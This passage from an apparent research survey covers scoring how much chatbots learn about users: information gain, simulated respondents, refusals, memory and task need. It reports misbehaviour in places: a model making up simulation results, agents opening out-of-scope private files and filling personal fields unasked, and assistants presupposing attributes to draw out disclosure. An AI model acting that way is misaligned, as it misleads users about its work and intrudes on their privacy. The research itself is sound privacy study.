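Filbry and colleagues then gave models a fictional protein to classify, along with a prior and the exact probability of every test result. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than that of a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own tests. With reasoning, recent models came very close to the correct posterior. In a harder version that needed simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run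 code. Once it could, it did about as well as the program.

They also suggest that modern reasoning models may no longer need the strict scaffolding of BED-LLM, which would help an evaluator who wants to use a model as a reader. But the protein task supplied all the probabilities, whereas a reader estimating age from a first phone has to know how common each phone was among people of each age. Reasoning helps with the arithmetic, but it can't supply those frequencies if the model doesn't know them.

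A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a tested probability. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* had GPT-5.2 rate its confidence in each inferred attribute on a scale of 1 to 6, and 15 users rated the inferences' accuracy. The two sets of ratings were only moderately correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.41. The reasoning version of the model also did not infer an age for five of the 15 users, so an evaluator's prompt should require a probability for every age band.

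### Whether simulated users answer like people

The replies may be a bigger problem. If a model exaggerates the differences between groups, its answers will reveal more about the user than real ones would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to large surveys. In the US data, people's political views explained about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the simulations.

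For example, suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. If 66% of one group and 34% of the other say yes, group membership explains about 10% of the variation in the answers, and the expected information gain (EIG) is 0.075 bits. If the figures are 90% and 10%, membership explains 64% of the variation and the EIG is 0.53 bits, about seven times as much.

The score stays inflated even with a good inference model. A model that knew the real rates would still give the stereotyped users a score of 0.30 bits, because it would guess right more often than it would with real people. The lower limit applies to the information in the simulated answers, so it can be well above the EIG for real people. If the inference model shares the stereotype, a test on real answers will reveal it. For example, a model that expects rates of 90% and 10% would score −0.23 bits on people whose real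 rates are 66% and 34%.

Simulated answers can also be too uniform within a group. If every simulated user named the most common first phone for their age band, all users under 30 would say "a smartphone", all those from 30 to 49 "a keypad mobile", and all the oldest "landline only". The phone question would then score 1.57 bits instead of 0.58. *Necessary for What?* (2026) warns that drawing one answer per simulated respondent can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous.

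Thin profiles contribute to this. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that a language model cannot distinguish between two 67-year-old white women with identical profiles, even if one eats 800 kilocalories a day and the other 2,200. Richer profiles help only if the added details are realistic.

Some studies find that models exaggerate the differences between groups, but *Necessary for What?* reports that models flatten them, which would make a question look safer than it is. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work that found both flattening and caricature. An evaluator therefore can't correct the scores by dividing them all by a fixed number.

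The ranking of questions may be more reliable than the scores. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, found that answers from simulated respondents predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of the four group divisions tested. But the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than real people did, so their answers would still be a poor basis for a score in bits.

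### Better answer distributions

An evaluator can avoid some of the uniformity by asking a model what percentage of people would choose each answer, instead of asking it for individual answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 92 questions from three surveys. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match with a demographic group's real answers, stated percentages averaged 81% for five leading models, and repeated single answers averaged 64%. Stated percentages did not score higher in every case, and they require a fixed list of answers.

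Telling the model which group to imitate did not reliably help. For stated percentages, the average match rose only from 80% to 81%. That is worrying for a privacy score, which depends entirely on differences between groups. If a model gave every age band the national average, it could match each band fairly well, yet every question would score zero. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) also warns that accurate averages don't guarantee accurate links with demographic attributes, and compares the age gap directly.

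Real data helped more. Kambhatla and colleagues trained a simple regression to convert a model's percentages into the real ones. For instance, if the survey figure is usually much lower when the model predicts 60%, the regression would lower that prediction. This improved the match in 95% of the combinations of survey, model and method, and as few as one to ten real answer distributions could be enough. However, it made the match worse for some groups, so an evaluator should check the groups separately.

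### Whether simulated users share what real users would

A real user may also refuse to answer, or leave out the revealing part. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, tested whether models can predict such choices. They had nine language models predict how 1,000 participants from five studies of privacy in chatbots and similar systems answered questions about sharing data. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 40.4%. Most of the questions had four or five possible answers, and a prediction usually had to match the participant's answer exactly.

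Giving the models a user's demographics barely improved their accuracy. Adding the user's experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy raised average accuracy from about 35% to 38.6%. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference. Users with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict, possibly because the models treated them as happy to share their data.

Estimating the EIG doesn't require a correct prediction for each person, since errors about individuals can cancel out within an age band. But the models seem to misjudge whole types of user, and those errors won't cancel. An evaluator can at least treat nonresponse separately, by first scoring the question as if everyone answers and then using real data on who does.

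### Choosing between the two routes

| | Population data | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new question | A new survey, if no suitable one exists | About 2,000 model calls for 1,000 simulated users |
| Coverage | Questions with a fixed list of answers that somebody has asked | Any question, including open ones, at any point in a conversation |
| Checking | Anyone can inspect the rates and dispute them | The evaluator needs real answers for comparison |
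| Main errors | Small samples, missing groups, the wrong population | Stereotypes, uniform answers, clues the inference model misses |

Population data are still the better choice for a short, fixed list of questions if the surveys exist, but only language models are practical for the thousands of questions a chatbot makes up during conversations.

Surveys and language models work best together when an evaluator has many questions and a small survey budget. The evaluator first scores a few survey questions both ways. If the Instagram question scores 0.9 bits with the language models but 0.15 with the survey, the simulated users are probably stereotyped, and the evaluator can recalibrate their answers before scoring anything else. The evaluator then scores all the questions with the models and spends the survey budget on those with the highest scores, plus a random sample of the rest. The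 random sample can catch revealing questions that scored low because the simulation flattened the differences between groups.

Language models may not fill the gaps that surveys leave for small groups. *Necessary for What?* suggests that models' knowledge may be most limited for those groups and for combinations of attributes, so the toilet question would still need answers from patients.

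## Refusals, assumptions and memory across a conversation

A chatbot can learn a great deal about a user over a conversation even if no single question is very revealing. To score the conversation, an evaluator has to know how to combine what the separate answers reveal, and what to do when the user refuses to answer, lies, or doesn't correct the chatbot's guess.

### How the gains add up

Under the *chain rule* for mutual information, the total expected information gain (EIG) of a series of questions is the sum of each question's gain given everything before it. With R₁, R₂ and R₃ for the replies:

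total EIG = gain from R₁ + gain from R₂ once R₁ is known + gain from R₃ once R₁ and R₂ are known + …

*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) proves this for experiments in which each step depends on earlier results. One of its examples is a survey of political opinions that uses each answer to choose the next question, much as a chatbot does. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) extends the proof to replies that depend on both the unknown quantity and the earlier conversation. This covers the user who grew up in a valley with no mobile signal.

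The rule is about averages over all the ways a conversation could go. Within a single transcript, the realised gains add up exactly, because the entropy after one reply is the entropy before the next.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are 40 or over, so a user's age group starts with one bit of uncertainty. The chatbot asks questions such as what their first games console was, what they watched after school and how they first bought music. Each question has a typical "older" reply, which 80% of the older users and 20% of the younger ones give. Within each age group, replies to different questions are independent.

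| Questions asked | Total gain (bits) | Average gain from the latest question (bits) | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 98% |

An evaluator who flagged every question above 0.3 bits would flag "Are you 40 or over?", which scores a full bit, but none of these ten. A lower threshold would catch the first question but still miss most of the later ones, because each reply has less uncertainty left to remove. Adding up the ten scores as if each question came first gives 2.8 bits, when there was only one bit to learn. The evaluator needs a running total, with each question's gain calculated from the conversation before it.

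*Loose Lips* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations between AI agents. Private information leaked per turn peaked in the first turn or two and then fell for almost every model. Yet with reasoning models, six-turn conversations leaked more than one-turn conversations. For one small model, the leakage rate rose from about 0.016 to 0.049.

A question can score zero on its own and still help reveal something about the user. "Is your partner's birthday in the same half of the year as yours?" alone reveals nothing about when the user was born, and neither does "When is your partner's birthday?" Together, the answers reveal which half of the year the user was born in, which is one bit. The chain rule assigns 0 bits to the first question and 1 bit to the second. An auditor who uses a conversation prior will therefore catch the second question, while one who uses a population prior will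 catch neither.

Foster and colleagues point out that picking the most informative question at each step is not always best, because some questions make later ones more informative. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) therefore trains its question-chooser on the cumulative information gain. A chatbot trained the same way to learn about its users could start asking preparatory questions that look harmless.

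Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, proposes a simpler running score. It gives each type of personal information a weight, such as 0.6 for a name or a salary, 0.5 for a location and 0.3 for an employer, and increases every weight as more types appear:

score = Σ weight × (1 + α × number of other types so far)

If α is 0.1, for example, the score rises to 0.6, 1.21, 1.68 and then 2.6 as a user reveals their name, city, employer and salary in turn. Once the score reaches a set threshold, the software replaces the personal details throughout the conversation history with invented ones before the language model reads it. Panjwani tried thresholds between 1.5 and 2.5 on four synthetic conversations.

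This score needs no population data, but it treats London and a village of 200 people alike. It always scores a combination of facts higher than the sum of their separate scores, even when the facts overlap, as an employer and a salary do. It covers only listed types of information, so the answer "A Nokia 3310" would add nothing.

### A refusal is also an answer

A user may decline to answer. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, allow for this by multiplying a question's EIG by the chance of a response:

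effective EIG = P(response) × EIG

One method estimates which of several products a population prefers. A long list of options can yield more information per answer, but tired respondents may skip it. The method therefore uses earlier responses to estimate the response rate for each list length. A skipped question leaves the estimated preferences unchanged. In a simulation with seven products and 100 questions, the final squared error was about 0.012. Ignoring the response rate raised it to 0.015, which was worse than the 0.013 from asking random questions.

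That is reasonable if people skip questions because the list is long. But a user may decline a health question because of what the answer would be. Suppose the chatbot asks directly about the bowel disease, which 100 of 10,000 users have. Of those 100, 60 decline to answer and 40 say yes, while 495 of the healthy users decline and the rest say no. These are the same proportions as for a "yes" to the toilet question, so a refusal raises the probability of disease from 1% to 10.8%. The observer's accuracy about users with the disease rises by 4.72 bits on average. It would rise by 2.66 bits if refusals were treated as uninformative.

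The chain rule also gives the correct EIG here. It is the gain from learning whether the user answers at all, plus the response rate times the gain from the answers of those who do:

0.016 + (0.94 × 0.039) ≈ 0.053 bits

Multiplying the original 0.081 bits by the response rate gives 0.076, which is too high even though it leaves out the evidence from refusals. A smaller share of the people who answer have the disease, so their answers remove less uncertainty. The response-adjusted score can therefore be too high or too low when refusals depend on the attribute.

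People draw conclusions from refusals. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on withholding personal information. Observers trusted people less for choosing to withhold it, and the people who withheld it didn't foresee this. Discover Magazine describes one experiment in which participants playing an employer preferred a candidate who admitted using drugs to one who left the question blank. These results show how people judge a refusal, but not how often their suspicion is right.

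Refusal rates also depend on the setting. In the experiment in *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?*, participants chose "no answer" for an average of 0.26 personal items in the control group, 0.54 when the researchers had made them more aware of privacy, and 0.11 when the researchers had also encouraged trust in the study's privacy. Refusal rates measured on a sign-up form therefore may not apply in a friendly chat.

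### False and evasive answers

*Negative Surveys* notes that sensitive questions lead some people to give false answers and discourage others from taking part. The answer table can allow for lies as it does for users who misremember their first phone, by recording what people say. Suppose 40% of users with the disease say they don't have it, and nobody else lies. A "yes" still proves that a user has the disease, but a "no" lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.4%. For users with the disease, the average gain in accuracy falls from 6.64 bits to 3.46.

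A lie protects the user only if the observer can't work out the truth from it. If every user understated their age by five years, an observer who knew this could add the five years back, and "How old are you?" would score as high as before.

Evasive replies need their own column in the table, or an inference model that can interpret them. A user who answers "Old enough to remember cassettes" hasn't stated an age but is unlikely to be in the youngest age band. If the evaluator counted that reply as a refusal, the score would omit what it reveals about the user's age.

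It is hard to guess the right lying rates from how sensitive a question seems. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) tests a statistical model of how people answer such questions. In data from Hong Kong, the model failed the test for a question about whether respondents considered themselves Hong Kongese. It passed for a question about supporting violence in pursuit of political rights, which is probably more sensitive. An evaluator should therefore check an answer model for each question or, without the data to do so, try several lying rates and report the range of scores.

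### What memory changes

A chatbot can also learn about users by making an assumption and seeing how they react. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* shows how common this becomes when a chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

In the main experiment, a language model played 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a real respondent to a US census survey. Every user had 80 sessions of up to ten turns with an assistant. Four models served as the assistant: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. After each session, the assistant's model wrote a summary. The assistant could read all the earlier summaries only when memory was on, but the summaries accumulated either way.

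The same model then estimated the user's attributes from the full set of summaries. Because it had a complete record in both settings, any difference had to come from how memory changed the conversations. By the end, the model correctly estimated 59.3% of attribute values with memory and 53.3% without. Overlapping attributes count for less in both figures.

| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
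| User turns that disclose a value: first session | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| User turns that disclose a value: opening turns of later sessions | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| User turns that disclose a value: all other turns of later sessions | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Responses that carry forward a value from an earlier session | 38.1% | 0% |
| Responses that assume a value without any basis | 7.1% | 10.9% |
| Responses with an open question about an attribute | 10.7% | 14.2% |

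The first two rows show almost no difference because the assistant has nothing to remember in the first session and hasn't spoken yet in an opening turn. The gap appears only after it has responded. In one example, a user mentioned changing shifts, the assistant treated the shifts as known in a later session, and the user confirmed them and added a detail, which the summary then recorded for next time.

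The last row matters most for scoring. With memory, the assistant asked fewer open questions, but its records revealed more about the user. An evaluator who counted only open questions would have rated the assistant more discreet with memory than without it.

To test whether these assumptions reinforce themselves, the researchers removed every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's responses for ten sessions. First-time disclosures of those attributes fell from 58 to 37 per 1,000. The drop was 2.3 times what the researchers had predicted from each edit's effect on the user's next message alone. Scoring each response only by the user's next message would therefore miss much of its effect.

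Refusing to discuss a subject could still reveal something about the user. In separate runs, the researchers told the simulated users not to state their attributes and rejected messages that did. When the assistant mentioned health insurance, uninsured users declined to discuss it 21% of the time and insured users 7%, so a refusal would triple the odds that a user was uninsured. The model's next estimate was right for 41% of uninsured users after a refusal and 27% otherwise. For insured users, it was right 71% of the time after a refusal and 90% otherwise. Accuracy therefore rose by 14 percentage points for uninsured users and fell by 19 for insured users, a difference of 33 points. The corresponding differences were 30 points for not being a citizen and 21 for having a disability.

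These figures are associations, because the simulated users chose when to refuse. Their choices reflect what one language model treats as sensitive, and real people may differ.

The effect of memory persists with stronger inference models. Given the same records, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly inferred 66.3% of attribute values with memory and 58.5% without. Kimi K3 correctly inferred 64.8% with memory and 57.3% without.

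There is also a little evidence from real people. Researchers asked eight participants not to state any of eight attributes, then gave each of them 30 sessions with an assistant whose memory was on for half the sessions. The inference model correctly identified 31 attributes for the first time while memory was on and seven while it was off, and the number was higher with memory on for every participant. For seven of the eight, the model correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't remember stating. Eight people are too few to measure the size of the effect.

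A short instruction removed most of the extra leakage caused by memory. The researchers told the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask users to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them in that session. With the two open-weight models, leakage fell from 58% to 53%, the same as without memory. Helpfulness stayed about the same on a five-point scale, but coherence with earlier sessions fell from 4.5 to 4.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recovered no more from these records than from those without memory. Kimi K3 still recovered 58% from the Qwen records, compared with 53% without memory.

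### Scoring an assumption as a question

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* distinguishes three ways a chatbot can present a value to the user. It can state the value, as in "You're over 50, so take a second rest day." It can ask a *confirmation question*, such as "You're over 50, right?" Or it can make a *presupposition* by saying something that suits only some users, such as advice on running after the menopause, without stating the value.

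All three work like a yes-or-no question that the chatbot has already answered. To score one, the evaluator writes down the implied value, lists the ways the user might react, and estimates how likely each reaction is if the value is right and if it is wrong. The evaluator then calculates EIG as usual.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a runner is over 50, and the chatbot recommends the second rest day on that assumption. With invented rates, leaving out refusals:

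| Reaction | If over 50 | If not | Probability of over 50 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Corrects | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Lets it pass | 70% | 70% | 60% |

The uncertainty about whether a user is over 50 starts at 0.97 bits, and 30% of users reply to the remark in a way that removes all of it, so the remark scores 0.29 bits. Asking "Are you over 50?" would score 0.97 bits if everyone answered truthfully. Counting questions would give the remark a score of zero because it isn't a question.

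Silence reveals nothing in this example because users let right and wrong guesses pass equally often. If they corrected 80% of wrong guesses instead, silence would raise the probability of being over 50 from 60% to 84%, and the remark would score 0.65 bits. The simulated users were closer to the first case. When not told to keep their attributes private, they corrected only 31% of the wrong values the assistant carried forward. When they neither corrected a wrong value nor refused to discuss it, the assistant's summary recorded it 65% of the time. An evaluator who treats silence as agreement would make the same mistake.

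If the chatbot were already 95% certain from its memory that the runner was over 50, the same remark would score only 0.09 bits. Such remarks could stay under any per-question threshold, so they too belong in the running total.

Presuppositions are harder to find in a transcript than questions because they have no fixed form. The researchers used a language model to label them. Its labels for the type of remark agreed only moderately with human annotators' labels, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Auditors who use such labels should check a sample by hand, since a presupposition that the model misses gets no score.

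## How much the task needs the answer

An evaluator has to decide how much the task needs each answer, because a running total of how much a chatbot has learned about a user doesn't show whether it had a good reason to ask. "Needs" can mean that the chatbot can't complete the task without the answer, that the answer would change the response, or that the answer would improve the response on average.

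### Three meanings of need

Suppose a parent asks how much of a children's medicine to give, and the dose depends on body weight. The chatbot can't name a specific safe dose without asking what the child weighs, so it needs the answer in all three senses. But this depends on how the evaluator describes the task. If the task is to help the parent find the dose, the chatbot can list the dose for each weight range and let the parent pick the right one, without ever learning the child's weight.

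A change in the response is weak evidence that the task needs the user's answer, since a chatbot can make any answer look needed by mentioning it. If a user asks for a lentil soup recipe, the chatbot could ask which country they live in, but it could also write the recipe without knowing. With the answer, it might use cups for an American cook and grams for a French one, but the improvement is small, and the chatbot could achieve it by giving both. If it asked for the user's name instead, it could add "Here's your soup, Anna", which would change the response without improving the soup.

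In the strictest sense, a chatbot needs no personal information to write a twelve-week running plan, even though the plan might make an injured knee worse. To count a question about knee injuries as necessary, an evaluator has to say that a harmful plan doesn't complete the task. But completion then depends on the quality of the response, and the evaluator has to say how good is good enough.

### Task gain

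The third meaning avoids that cut-off. The *task gain* of a question is the expected improvement in the chatbot's help if it has the answer:

task gain = Σ P(r) × V(best response after reply r) − V(best response without asking)

V is the average value of a response to the users who would get it, on a scale the evaluator chooses. Suppose that a fifth of the people who ask for a running plan have recently injured a knee, and that the chatbot can offer a standard plan or a gentle one. With invented scores out of 100:

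| | No recent injury (80% of users) | Recent injury (20% of users) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard plan for everyone | 80 | 20 | 68 |
| Gentle plan for everyone | 60 | 70 | 62 |
| Plan chosen after asking | 80 | 70 | 78 |

If the chatbot doesn't ask, its best option is to give everyone the standard plan, which scores 68 on average. Asking raises the average to 78, so the task gain is 10 points. All of the benefit goes to injured users, whose plans improve by 50 points each. As with the expected information gain (EIG), it helps to report the largest effect on any group alongside the average.

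Task gain works like probability gain but uses the value of the help instead of the chance of a correct guess, so it is zero if no reply would change which response is best. It can't be negative if the chatbot makes the best use of the reply and the evaluator ignores the burden of asking. If the user finds the question tiresome, the evaluator can subtract that burden.

By this measure, even the first-phone question has some use. Suppose runners aged 50 or over get 75 points from a plan with extra rest days and 60 from the standard plan, while younger runners get 70 and 80. In the broader group from the earlier phone table, 30% of users are 50 or over. If the chatbot asks nothing, its best choice is to give everyone the standard plan, which averages 74 points. Asking for the user's age raises the average to 78.5. Asking about the first phone raises it to about 76, because the chatbot can give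 extra rest days to the users who had only a landline, 88% of whom are 50 or over.

That two-point gain comes entirely from what the phone suggests about the user's age, so the phone would add nothing if the chatbot already knew the age. An evaluator who finds a positive task gain for an indirect question should therefore check whether the chatbot could have asked openly for the fact it needs. Here, asking for the user's age would help more than twice as much, and the user could decline to answer.

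Task gain also depends on what the chatbot would do without the answer. Suppose 1% of the people who want a soup recipe are allergic to nuts. A soup with a nut topping is worth −1,000 points to them and 80 to everyone else, while a soup without nuts is worth 75 to everyone. Asking about allergies gains about 11 points per user on average if the chatbot would otherwise recommend the nut topping to everyone, but only about 5 if it would leave the nuts out by default. The formula uses the best response available without asking, which here is the soup without nuts. If an evaluator instead used the actual response of a chatbot that recommends nuts to everyone, the chatbot's bad design would count as a reason to collect health data.

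### Data minimisation

The closest legal principle is *data minimisation*, in Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law of 2016. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) summarises it as limiting processing to the data necessary for a specified purpose. How much data is necessary depends heavily on how the purpose is worded. "To write a running plan" requires hardly any personal data, while "to write a plan that suits the runner" could justify questions about age, injuries and sleep. The principle doesn't specify a measure, so researchers who test software against it have had to choose their own.

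### Deciding in advance what a task requires

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest meaning of need. It tests AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 1,182 invented cases in fields such as healthcare, finance and education. Before running any agent, the researchers listed the minimum data each task requires. They included an item only if removing it would prevent the task from being completed correctly, and left out data that would only confirm a result or add context. A task could have several equally valid minimum lists.

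In one case, a user asks for a particular scholarship report, which is a Word file containing everything the committee needs. A spreadsheet with the same name also includes details of psychiatric treatment. An agent that opens both files goes beyond the task's scope, even if it never mentions the treatment.

The ten agents took in out-of-scope data in 6.8% to 52% of cases. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that completed only 54% of the tasks, had the lowest rate. An agent that refused every task would have a rate of zero, so Zhang, Han and colleagues also computed the rate among completed tasks alone. It was higher for every agent, ranging from 7.6% to 54%.

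Agents that completed more tasks generally took in more unneeded data, but completing tasks didn't require it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed about 86% of the tasks, yet GPT-5.1 went out of scope in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models.

Having people write such lists is slow. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used language models for most of the work. It studied assistants that remember facts about a user and write to other people on the user's behalf, for instance to arrange travel. Three models picked out any explicit constraint in each remembered fact, such as a meeting at a fixed time, then judged for each of ten tasks whether the reply had to address that constraint. A constraint didn't count as required merely because it would help personalise the reply. All three models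 agreed on 94.5% of the 660 pairs of constraint and task, and the researchers labelled the other 36 by hand.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Many pairs are probably easy, because a constraint on one activity is irrelevant to arrangements for another. The three models also followed the same written rules, so they could all make the same mistake.

When the task required none of the facts about a sensitive attribute, the researchers tested whether a separate model could guess the attribute from the assistant's reply. The model might guess correctly by luck or from harmless details, so they repeated the test with the sensitive facts deleted from the assistant's memory and subtracted the rate of correct guesses in that test. When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the attribute, but in 21% of cases after the subtraction, the guesser's first choice was right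 for at least one of five replies. To measure task gain, an evaluator similarly needs to compare the chatbot's response with the one it would have given without the answer.

*PrivacyPeek* audits the data that agents fetch with their tools, and *InferPriv* audits messages to third parties. Neither benchmark scores questions put to the user. A closer precedent is MyPhoneBench, the test in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Agents operate ten imitation phone apps and can get a protected item, such as the user's phone number, only by requesting it. The test grades each request as required, plausible, unnecessary or forbidden, with a larger penalty at each step after "required".

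The intermediate grades suit chatbots, since many of their questions are useful but not essential. But MyPhoneBench grades only formal requests for stored data, and none of its privacy scores counts the ordinary questions that agents can also ask the user. The simulated user grants every request, so the test can't show whether an agent would manage without the data after a refusal.

Tang and colleagues combine need and success differently from *PrivacyPeek*, by measuring the share of all tasks that an agent completes with a privacy score of at least 0.7. Of the single-session tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 83% but met both conditions on only 47%. The most common failing, which was unrelated to permission, was that agents filled in optional personal fields with details they already had, apparently because the fields were there.

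### Removing a fact and looking at the result

An evaluator can remove a fact and see whether the response gets worse, instead of asking someone whether the fact is necessary. Zhou and colleagues did this with real prompts from chatbot users and with medical and legal exam questions. Their software can delete each personal detail, make it vaguer ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or leave it alone. It starts with the most heavily censored version of the prompt and restores details step by step, trying the more private versions first. It stops at the first version whose response passes a quality check. For the users' prompts, a response passes if a judge model rates it no worse than the response to the original prompt.

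| Model that answers the users' prompts | Details deleted | Details made vaguer | Details kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

The prompts are the same in every row, but the smallest model needed most of the details to reproduce the quality of its original responses, while GPT-5 needed very few. Need therefore depends on the model as well as the task. If an evaluator measured need separately for each chatbot, personal questions would be easiest to justify for the weakest one. It seems fairer to measure need with one capable model and apply the result to every chatbot.

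The deletion rates need a qualification, because the software replaces placeholders with the original details before judging a response. If a user wants a letter signed with their name, the model can sign it "[NAME1]" without being given the name, and the software fills it in afterwards. A chatbot without such software would have to ask for the name or leave a blank.

Zhou and colleagues also had the models predict which details they needed, without running the search. Judged against the search results for GPT-5, most predictions kept more personal information than necessary, often by making a detail vaguer when deleting it would have done no harm. This is a reason to distrust a chatbot's explanation of why it asked a question. The search isn't perfect either, since some predictions hid more than its result did and still passed the quality check.

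One possible way to adapt the test to questions is to have the chatbot respond to a simulated user twice, once with the question and answer in the conversation and once without them. A judge scores both responses, and the average difference over many users estimates the task gain. The judge has to see the user's full profile. Otherwise, when the knee question is missing, the judge might give full marks to a standard plan that would hurt this runner.

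### Facts that matter only together

The benefit of a fact depends on what the user is trying to do, and on what else the chatbot knows. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, measured both effects with 384 prompts that each contained exactly five sensitive statements. They removed one statement at a time, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the original and the shortened prompt, and scored the answers with a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how good people would find a response. Some of the average changes were:

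| Statement removed | What the user wanted | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Social and family ties | A task carried out | −14.25 |
| Health | Personal conversation | −5.78 |
| Health | A task carried out | +0.19 |
| Finances | Information | +0.56 |

Health information helped in one setting and slightly hurt results in another. A fixed list of "sensitive but necessary" types of data would therefore be wrong for many conversations, so an evaluator has to measure how much each kind of task needs the information. Liu and colleagues attribute the small improvements to the removal of distractions, but changes that small could also be noise.

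They then removed the statements in pairs and calculated how far the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate ones:

interaction = change from removing both − (change from removing A + change from removing B)

The interaction between health and the category of interests, beliefs and opinions was −6.05, so losing both caused a drop about six points larger than the two separate drops combined. The interaction between behaviour and social ties was +4.14, so losing both caused a smaller drop than the sum. The paper illustrates such an overlap with a user who says they are a student and so hardly needs to add that they study.

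Testing questions one at a time can mislead an evaluator in two ways. A chatbot needs both a child's weight and the strength of the syrup to work out how many millilitres of a medicine to give. If it has neither, one answer alone doesn't give the volume, so each question looks useless. The opposite happens when a chatbot has asked for both the user's age and the year they left school. Removing either answer does almost no harm, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both could spoil the plan. The evaluator can calculate each question's gain given the answers before it, as with the EIG, and test closely related questions as a group.

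The size of these interactions is uncertain. The largest that Liu and colleagues report for any pair of statement types and user aim is +47.8 points, more than three times as large as any effect in the table above. The 384 prompts are divided among many combinations, so some averages may be based on very few cases. The points are also a model's prediction of human approval, so an evaluator can't use them to judge whether a running plan is safe.

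### Rewarding useful questions

A chatbot that never asked anything would do well on most privacy tests but often give poor help. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the concern that language models ask too little. Its benchmark, VagueBench, removes information from complete requests made by users of a commercial assistant. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes "Help me work on this article." A simulated user knows the full request and reveals a missing piece only when the model asks a question that matches it.

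The seven models tested asked a question first for at most 11% of the vaguest requests. Telling one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask more raised its rate from 2% to 47%, but it then also questioned 43% of the users whose requests were already complete. Training worked better, and the trained model asked a question for 91% of the vaguest requests and only 5% of the complete ones. The training rewarded each question for the missing details it recovered immediately and for how well the final answer was likely to cover the original request. A question that recovered nothing received a lower reward than the average for that point in the conversation.

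Zhang, Bao and colleagues say that their reward credits only information causally required for the final answer, but the formula credits the pieces that annotators marked in the user's original request. Those pieces only partly overlap with what the task needs. If a user had written "I'm recently divorced and want to run 10 kilometres" and an annotator had recorded the divorce as a detail, a model would earn credit for asking about the divorce. Removing each piece and checking the answer, as in the removal tests, would show which pieces matter.

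The reward also doesn't depend on how sensitive a question is. A question about a diagnosis and a question about bullet points earn the same credit if each recovers one piece of information. The paper warns that such training could produce models that ask for personal information they don't need. It recommends limiting what a deployed model may ask, auditing questions about sensitive attributes, and giving users a clear way to decline.

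Real users can appreciate being asked questions, even about their health. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which a total of 163 people in the US talked to an AI assistant about their own health questions. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before answering to one that answered immediately. One said they normally had trouble working out how much information to give.

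The largest study had 130 participants, who each tried an assistant designed to ask for context and an ordinary one, in random order. When they compared the two directly, they preferred the one that asked for context on helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its responses and how well it understood their goals. They had no clear preference on efficiency or on which assistant they would choose next time. Unlike the ordinary one, the assistant that asked for context showed questions and answers in separate columns, so the layout may explain some of the preference.

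These ratings show that people felt better helped. Sayres and colleagues didn't measure whether the information was medically better, as measuring task gain would require, and participants didn't rate privacy. Need also varied between users. In a smaller study, the people who preferred the ordinary assistant generally said their questions didn't need so much detail.

### Who decides what is needed

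An example in *InferPriv* shows how judgements of need can differ. A user with type 1 diabetes is travelling to a conference, and the organiser asks whether the hotel should know about any special accommodations. The assistant requests a refrigerator to store insulin. The three model judges had labelled the user's insulin as unnecessary to the reply, on the grounds that taking it is her own affair, so the request counted as a leak. They also unanimously labelled her vegetarian diet as unnecessary, although the hotel was providing breakfast. The user might well disagree with both judgements.

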